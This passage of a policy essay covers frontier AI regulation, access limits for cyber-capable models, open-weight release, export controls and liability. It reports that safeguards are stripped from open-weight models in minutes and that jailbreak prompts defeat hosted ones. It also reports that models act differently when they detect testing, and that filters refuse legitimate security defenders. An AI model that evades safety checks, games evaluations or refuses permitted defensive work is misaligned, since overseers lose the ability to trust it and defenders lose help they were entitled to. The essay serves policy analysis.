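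The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would license safety auditors instead of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would license these auditors, called "independent verification organisations". Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would each have to retain one.

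The auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the condition for a worthwhile deployment in the 100-deployer example, *g* + *B* > *pL*, and it also depends on an estimate of *p* that nobody can check directly. The developer would choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. The bill allows this, but requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors are independent of the industry.

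If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

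This power is narrow. It covers only a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so it would not apply to spam or deepfakes. Help with weapons counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available, which amounts to a test of marginal risk. The orders would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not to independent deployers who merely run copies of those models.

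The bill would also restrain the federal government, because these orders would be its only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump already runs what amounts to a licensing regime, in near-total secrecy and with no explicit authority from Congress. It says he decides which standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. The bill would set deadlines for such decisions, require written reasons and involve a judge. A future administration might still avoid the procedure by citing other grounds, such as export control.

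In exchange, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at laws like California's and New York's. States could still regulate deployers and users.

By December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, which was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors in November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill, because bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control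 both chambers, while the White House remains Republican.

Other proposals would go further. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework comes closest to a true licence because it would require companies to have a charter to operate. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether someone who fine-tunes models at home would need a charter.

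| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No deployment; it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No deployment; it requires disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | A developer's work on a model or use of it, for up to 45 or 90 days per order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | A company's model, in emergencies such as loss of control |
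| Jayapal's charter plan | Framework only | An uncharted company's operations, and high-risk systems before release |

### Refusals that stop defenders

A classifier works from the words of a request, and an engineer tracing a break-in may type the same words as the attacker. Hugging Face's staff ran into refusals while investigating an attack, when quick answers matter most. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and warns that they can slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

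Even an accurate filter blocks many honest requests when attackers are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 security requests came from attackers, a filter that blocked 91.5% of those and 2% of the honest ones would stop about 92 attackers' requests and nearly 2,000 honest ones. About 96% of the blocked requests would be honest.

Developers respond that they can vet defenders and then relax the filter for them. They can also limit the restrictions to a few fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. That loss is small, but it is weak evidence of the loss in security work, where the safeguards are meant to intervene most.

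Vetting in advance helps a security firm that applied months ago much more than a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night and has never applied. Gatekeepers could offer temporary access to anyone who can prove control of the affected systems, but an attacker who had taken over those systems might pass the same test. Enrolling likely victims, including volunteer software maintainers, before they need help is probably better.

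### Countries and small firms left out

Any list of trusted organisations leaves out others that need the same protection. According to Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, security start-ups and allied governments were disappointed to find only a few American corporations on Anthropic's first list. Leicht argues that restricting access also slows innovation, because start-ups and other ambitious deployers discover many of the best uses. Daybreak, for example, bans customer-facing use, so a small security company can use it internally but needs a separate partner arrangement with OpenAI to build it into a product.

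Both developers have widened access since then. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States with groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. It reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes putting the model inside Anthropic's own security product and, soon, its partners' tools, which lets smaller firms benefit from the model without unrestricted use of it.

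These numbers are still small. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's 2,000 would be at most 2% of that. The harm from being left out also depends on how soon attackers get similar tools. A delay of a few months is tolerable if attackers face it too, but if published weights or a careless rival give them the capability first, access limits hold back only the people who follow them.

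But removing security limits would not end the shortage. Leicht also attributes it to the computing power needed to serve each customer and the US government's interest in controlling a strategic technology. Someone has to ration scarce computing power even when a model is harmless. Leicht therefore recommends building more data centres, and suggests that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for them in exchange for guaranteed access. This deal would give a country some leverage if a company cut it off, but small or poor countries have less to offer.

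### A seller that chooses its customers

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a private company decided which organisations could use the model to protect themselves. Just Security calls the decision reasonable but objects that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill, since a different company might have released the model to everyone. But the developer could act within weeks, and it knew more about the model than any official did. Such superior knowledge was one of Shavell's reasons for preferring liability to regulation. The developer could keep both advantages without writing the admission rules alone. Toh and Jain would have an independent body set the access tiers and the evidence each requires. The developer could still run the checks, and the body could review its refusals.

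Developers that control access also earn money from the customers they admit, which creates a further conflict of interest. According to Fortune, OpenAI counts on defensive security for vital income and has made selling it a main task of its new chief revenue officer. Suppose a customer would bring a developer $1 million a year in profit, but with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of misuse costing $20 billion, an expected damage of $2 million a year. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only a tenth of any damage, it expects to lose $0.2 million a year, so it admits the customer. Unless the customer or other people gain at least another $1 million a year from the customer's work, admitting it does more harm than good.

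The same incentive can lead a gatekeeper to exclude people it should admit. For example, a profit-driven company would turn away a volunteer maintainer who would bring in $500 a year but cost $2,000 to vet, even if the volunteer's repairs protected millions of people.

Under OpenAI's rules, buying its services does not guarantee Daybreak approval, and both companies give some access away. These policies reduce the conflict, especially for volunteers and small utilities, but each company still decides how strictly to apply its own. Charging every applicant a vetting fee, approved or not, would weaken the incentive to admit risky customers, but it would also discourage volunteers unless someone else paid their fees.

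### Power in a few hands

Central limits give a lot of power to whoever runs them. Leicht expects the US government to use its control over frontier models as leverage in unrelated disputes, as he says it already does with trade and intelligence. The directive behind the Mythos 5 outage also covered Fable 5, and Anthropic described it as suspending all access to both models. The directive showed that a government could cut off even customers who had done nothing wrong.

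Some of this power would exist without access limits, because only a few organisations can afford to train frontier models. But limits let them decide who else may benefit. Laws can make that power easier to challenge. The deadlines and court review in the FRONTIER Act would make government orders easier to challenge, but they would not help a customer refused by a developer.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who, inside and outside a company, can stop a dangerous decision. They want the answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way of stopping the decision that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's account of Astra meets part of this standard. It gives dates and test results and describes a two-week pause in some training, but it does not name the person who decided that Astra was safe to release, or any outside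 body that could have overruled the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues' case for AI is an analogy, because it draws on fifty older mechanisms such as banking supervision. Still, a company could publish these answers without slowing its work.

Having several competing gatekeepers also limits the power of each, but it weakens control, again because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each gatekeeper wrongly refuses 20% of honest applicants and wrongly admits 10% of dishonest ones, and their errors are independent. With three gatekeepers, an honest applicant has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all of them, while a dishonest one has a 27% chance of being admitted by at least one. With ten, the dishonest applicant's chance rises to 65%.

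Gatekeepers could share lists of the applicants they refuse, which would make it harder for those applicants to try one gatekeeper after another. But one mistaken refusal could then lead every gatekeeper to turn away an honest applicant, so the lists would need an appeals process. When admitting one wrong applicant could be catastrophic, a few strict gatekeepers with an outside appeal are probably better than many independent ones. For abilities that mostly cause small harms, wrongful refusals matter more, and applicants are better off with several gatekeepers to choose from.

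## What can still be governed once a model's weights are public?

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet customers, watch for misuse and close accounts because they keep their models' weights on computers they control. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot retrieve the copies afterwards, so it permanently loses that control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as "one-directional". The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

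### Why publication is permanent

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy and share them, and deleting the original page does not disable those copies. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose its users or withdraw the model.

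Tse and colleagues add that a company hosting a model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while people with downloaded copies have to install the corrected version themselves, and many won't. A hosted service can also mark its output as AI-generated. Someone running their own copy can leave the marking out or remove it by fine-tuning, which makes deepfakes and phishing messages harder to trace.

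Many honest deployers want this permanence. As AISI notes, an open-weight model gives them a base that no provider can change or retire, and lets them keep their data on site. The export directive that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). No one could have cut off a hospital running a downloaded model this way, or a criminal running one.

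### How quickly safeguards come off

Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, describes tests with the AI safety group Alice in which the newspaper's journalists used free software to remove the protections from a Meta model in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware that the originals had refused. The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the protections from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

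Those download figures come from the tool's own creator, and automated systems inflate download counts. They still show that most users of an altered model do not need to alter it themselves, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues consider four kinds of people, from ordinary users to well-funded organisations, and likewise point out that a single release reaches all of them and that the stronger groups can do the difficult work for the weaker ones.

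Other tests had similar results. Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a security research group, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they examined, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's requests, but the refusals barely slowed the testers.

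Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, however, judged that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. The model also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI adds that anyone hosting the model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well they resist trickery.

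Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers can fix these weaknesses and look for customers who exploited them.

Removing a model's safeguards does not add capabilities, so a model without them is dangerous only if it could already do something dangerous. The risk therefore depends on how close published models are to the frontier.

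### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capability index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

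AISI concentrated on hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert. It also tested them on simulated company networks. One had about 20 machines and involved a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking.

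| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
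| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is still closing. They may also be too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers can train on public tests. The analysis also notes that outside companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the models look worse than they are and the gap look larger.

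The number of months by which open models trail closed ones also doesn't show how far apart their abilities are. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch's estimate of the lag puts GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with the closed frontier of January or February, before those jumps. July tests of Kimi K3 also showed a wide gap. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target, the most serious outcome ExploitBench measures, in 41 tasks. The strongest closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off.

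Published models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many tries may not need the best model.

### Why controls buy time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models what happens to access controls as a capability gets cheaper. Each actor weighs what the capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as chips improve, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth having. The regime that controls access is willing to let some of them have it but has to stop the rest, and the effort this takes grows until it may exceed what the regime can sustain.

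Suppose one untrusted group would pay $100 million for a capability, ten would pay at least $10 million, and 100 would pay at least $1 million. The capability costs $100 million at first, and its cost halves every year. The number of untrusted groups willing to pay the current price then doubles each year, from 1 at the start to 8 after three years and 128 after seven. If the authorities can stop up to 100 groups from getting the capability, they can keep it from all untrusted groups for about 6.6 years.

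An export rule that doubled the cost would delay this by one year. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, a control that multiplies it by *m* causes a delay of log *m* / log *f* years. In the example, a tenfold increase causes a delay of 3.3 years. If costs fell a thousandfold in five years, as in the projection that Kembery used, the same increase would cause a delay of only 20 months. The control also affects only groups whose budgets are close to the cost. An increase from $2 million to $4 million would not stop a state that would pay $100 million.

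Cheaper enforcement makes a budget last longer. Suppose the authorities find a method whose cost grows with the square root of the number of groups, perhaps by watching a few suppliers instead of every buyer. The same budget would then cover 10,000 groups and last about 13.3 years, twice as long. Sytsma recommends investing in cheaper enforcement for this reason.

According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the example, the authorities lose control because the cost keeps falling, enough untrusted groups want the capability at the lower price, and enforcement gets more expensive as the number of groups grows. Policy can do little about the falling cost, but it can make enforcement cheaper, and good defences can make the capability less valuable to an attacker. Sytsma's own conditions may differ from these, but the practical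 advice is similar. Governments should use controls to gain time, and use that time to work on defences and on the physical things an attacker still needs.

Publishing a model's weights lowers the cost of its capabilities in one step. If the price in the example fell overnight from $100 million to $1 million, 100 groups would want the capability and the authorities would immediately be at their limit. Sytsma's framework is theoretical, so it does not predict when a real control will fail.

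### Filtering the training data

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Later modification can't recover knowledge the model never had, though someone could try to teach it from scratch. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Patching works less well because it often hides knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

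OpenAI has filtered the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, but filtering does not fully prevent misuse. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can still follow one if a user supplies the document. Nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities, so developers may remove too little or the wrong things. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a filtered model might also be too naive to recognize when somebody was using it for harm.

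Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about particular pathogens without losing much else, but the knowledge needed to attack software is mostly the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A model that could not recognise a security flaw would be a poor programmer, and useless to someone in Stenberg's position.

### Testing before publication

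Because developers can't take back public weights, they have to find out before release what those weights make possible, including in versions that others might make. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune their own models for harm before release and measure the result. They also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for hosted ones, since monitoring and bans can reduce some of the risk from a hosted service. They would have developers fully release a model that passes, limit a doubtful one to vetted researchers or a hosted service first, and suspend the release of one that crosses a red line.

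The tests should also measure marginal risk. This risk can look small at every release and still add up, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the whole trend and move the threshold if necessary.

GLM-5.3 went through a version of this process in August 2026. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave access first to vetted security partners, then to customers of its hosted service, and then released the weights. This resembles the limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, and it took place while Z.ai could still decide not to release the weights. The trial was progress for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. But two weeks is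 short, and Z.ai had a commercial interest in deciding that the tests had gone well enough. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

Few governments require any of this. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models, which reportedly does not cover open ones. It had not published the text by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders do not know. China's rules, as Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters, aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. A legal power to halt a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help only if officials used it before the weights were published.

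### Sites that host models

Most people find open models through a few websites. Hugging Face carries thousands of versions with every safeguard removed, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe* by CFG, a European think tank. Hugging Face could delete these versions or require identity checks before a download. GitHub hosts software that strips safeguards. It bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that somebody could turn into an attack tool, because security researchers also need such code.

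Removing a model from a hosting site cannot stop a determined attacker, because copies survive elsewhere, but it could considerably reduce casual misuse. Nearly all downloads come from a small fraction of repositories, and someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate may give up if a search turns up nothing. Hosting sites can also look for modified versions of a particular model and warn its developer. Tse and colleagues mention hidden fingerprints that would identify a modified copy's origin, although fine-tuning can damage them.

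Companies that rent out computers have more influence over the use of the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few people can run them at home. A host that notices a customer attacking networks can cut that customer off. Tse and colleagues therefore think that misuse of the biggest open models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. Hosts don't have this control over smaller models that people run on their own computers.

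### Computing power and export rules

Governments can also monitor the computing power used to develop models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this threshold covers companies that train large models but misses people who remove safeguards from them, because removing safeguards takes almost no computing.

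Gomes would put the control in the hardware. A chip with an attestation mechanism can prove to an outsider what software it is running, and a rule could then cap how much computing the chip provides to unapproved software. Anyone could still download weights, but large-scale use would leave a record. Gomes concedes that many older chips lack such mechanisms, that checking chips in large numbers would be hard, and that the scheme raises civil-liberties problems. The scheme would also need most of the world's chipmakers and governments to take part. Gomes suggests an international body that would function like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

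Existing export rules target computing on a larger scale. The US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that would give companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also reports new licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

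The rule does very little about models that are already public. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 of them could hold Kimi K3, and a company with far fewer than 750 H100s could run several copies. The rule could slow the training of the next open models, since the leading ones come from Chinese developers, and so lengthen the lag, but how much is uncertain. DeepSeek trained its R1 model under earlier export restrictions, and Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a continuing criminal investigation into a Singapore data-centre company.

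US export law can restrict the weights of American models before anyone publishes them, as the June directive to Anthropic showed, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

### Physical inputs to a weapon

Sytsma expects that in the long run the most useful controls will be on whatever people need to turn a model's help into damage. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known pathogen sequences and check who the customer is. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of this kind among the measures that would help a society cope with open releases. Sellers of fertiliser and other chemical ingredients can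 make similar checks.

These checks work equally well whether someone uses a hosted model, a model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook. They also stay useful as models improve, at least until a model can help somebody avoid needing the restricted item. Their main weakness is that an attacker can look for the least careful supplier. If nineteen of twenty DNA companies screen their orders, the attacker only needs to find the twentieth, so screening has to be compulsory and international to be very effective.

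Hacking, fraud and deepfakes need no scarce materials that could be controlled. For hacking, the nearest equivalent to such controls is fixing software before attackers have the same tools. By AISI's estimate, defenders have 4 to 7 months to do this after a closed model first shows an ability. That may not be enough time for volunteer projects such as curl, whose maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports, let alone for organisations that are slow to install the fixes.

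### Should developers publish frontier weights?

The case for holding back the most capable models is that a developer who waits can still publish later, but one who publishes can't take the weights back. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it is worth $3 billion, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does $20 billion of net damage. Publishing now is worth $0.7 billion on average. If six months of testing would show which kind of model it is and would cost $0.3 billion in delayed benefits, waiting is worth $2.4 billion on average. Even if the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth $1.4 billion.

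Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that defenders are too slow to benefit from them as much as attackers do. Ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would speed up attacks. His warning should carry somewhat less weight because OpenAI sells closed models, but AISI, which has no product to sell, also describes a persistent risk of misuse.

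The benefit of delaying a model's release would be lost once a rival released an equally capable one, so one country's ban would achieve little while developers elsewhere keep releasing. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was already public while officials in Washington were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Delay is most useful when the developer is well ahead of everyone else who publishes model weights.

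More than 70 companies signed a letter against prohibition in July 2026. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that in December the Business Software Alliance urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that industries of all kinds benefit from the lower costs. These companies save money by using such models, which makes their claims about savings more credible, but not their claims about risks.

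*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues more fully against restriction. It holds that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only on firm evidence of a risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. It warns that broader restrictions would force everyone to rent essential technology from a few firms that outsiders cannot inspect. The commentary accepts independent tests before release, so its position is closer to that of Tse and colleagues than its title suggests.

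It dates from August 2025 and holds that the best models at the time gave attackers only negligible advantages. The break-ins that Anthropic has described since make this claim hard to maintain for hacking, but the trial with laboratory novices fits it reasonably well. Requiring firm evidence also works badly for rare disasters, because the firmest evidence would come only after a disaster had happened.

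Defenders of openness have a better example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help analyse the attack, so staff finished the investigation with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a defence built against one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos calls this overstated. One successful investigation does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall, but it does show that a ban would take away some security benefits.

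Gomes makes a different objection, that people who cannot get a model legally will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can audit their use. Only 39 countries host any public cloud data centres, and the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. For most countries, open weights are therefore the main way to have AI that another government cannot turn off.

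Gomes's argument for the displacement is stronger than the evidence for it. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but most people who do that are looking for convenience, and the tools are often ordinary hosted ones. Chip smuggling shows that some buyers will evade a rule, but not that the rule made things worse overall. And if nobody publishes a model's weights, people can move only to weaker models or stolen weights. Gomes is more persuasive about restrictions that leave people with no lawful option. Subsidised cloud access would keep more of them where somebody can monitor what they do.

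*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving American developers an exemption from antitrust law if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after independent risk tests. Developers want the exemption so that they can cooperate on security, especially on stopping rivals from training cheap copies on their models' answers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, and regular American releases might reverse that lead.

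The bargain would mainly protect deployers from hijacked agents and hidden flaws in their models. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow hijackers' instructions as agents built on American ones. But for people attacked with these models, an American model with its safeguards removed is no better than a Chinese model with its safeguards removed. Unless the law allowed for delay, a developer that had promised a release by March would lose its exemption if the model failed its tests in February, which could create pressure to pass it. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to their makers' business may be narrow. But the exemption could keep the best published models further behind the frontier, if copying closed models is a large part of how open ones catch up.

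### Are weights a form of speech?

In the United States, banning the publication of weights or requiring a licence for it might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. However, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.

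In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Model weights are harder to see as communication, because a training process produces them, nobody reads them for their meaning, and people want them for what they do. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is a way of sharing results.

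Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the answer turns out to be. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to enforce a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing office that followed those rules for AI models would have to show a judge promptly why a particular set of weights was too dangerous to publish. To do that, it would need good test results before the release.

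## Who should be liable when one party built the model and another changed it?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who changes them or what people build with them. Someone hurt by the result may have four parties to sue: the developer, the modifier who fine-tuned the model, the deployer who put it to use, and the user who gave it instructions. Each can blame the others. How the law divides liability among them affects how careful each one is and whether some of them go ahead at all.

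### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to control the heating in blocks of flats. It sells the agent to housing companies, which install it in 1,000 buildings. A caretaker tells the agent to cut the gas bill. The agent switches off a ventilation fan and the alarm attached to it, and carbon monoxide poisons a visitor. If this happens in one building in 10,000 each year and costs $5 million each time, the expected damage is $500 a year per building, or $500,000 a year for all 1,000.

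| Party | Possible precaution | Cost per year | Damage prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More safety training for the original model | $3 million | $250,000 |
| Modifier | An agent that cannot touch alarms | $40,000 | $475,000 |
| Housing companies | Blocking the agent's access to alarms, building by building | $100,000 | $475,000 |
| Caretakers | Checking the alarm every day | $1 million | $450,000 |

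In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Here, the modifier can avoid them most cheaply. The developer's extra training would be worth its price only if it also prevented as much damage in each of more than eleven other products, and the caretakers' checks would cost twice as much as the accidents.

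Who should be liable depends on the harm. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, its developer can leave the relevant papers out of the training data, while someone who turns the model into a chemistry tutor may never find out that it has this ability. If a user tells an agent to attack somebody, the user could have prevented the harm simply by not giving the instruction, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only users whom victims can find.

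If the law makes the wrong party liable, a contract can correct the mistake. If the developer were liable for every heating accident, and the modifier used the model through the developer's hosted service, the developer could require that the modifier's agent have no access to alarms. This is the kind of bargain Coase described. A developer that gives its weights away may never hear of the modifier, in which case it can only pay the damages or stop releasing weights. The law's choice of who is liable therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

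### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a party pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Both rules can lead to the same precautions, but they have different effects on how many people deploy models.

In the 100-deployer example, monitoring costs each deployer $1 million a year and halves its expected damage from $20 million to $10 million. If a court would call monitoring reasonable care, all 100 buy it under a negligence rule. They then owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the eighty with small gains keep deploying. Each of the eighty gains $9 million after paying for monitoring and causes $10 million of expected damage. Under strict liability they would owe that $10 million, so they stop. The table shows the group's annual gain or loss, assuming that every deployer could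 pay for its damage in full.

| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring halves the risk | −$200m | +$700m | +$780m |
| No precaution reduces the risk | −$200m | −$200m | +$600m |

The two rules work almost equally well when a known precaution removes much of the risk, but when no known precaution does, a negligence rule achieves nothing because nobody has been careless.

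In his essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of the driver of a large SUV who hits someone. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way. If a developer runs the usual safety tests and someone then bypasses the safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

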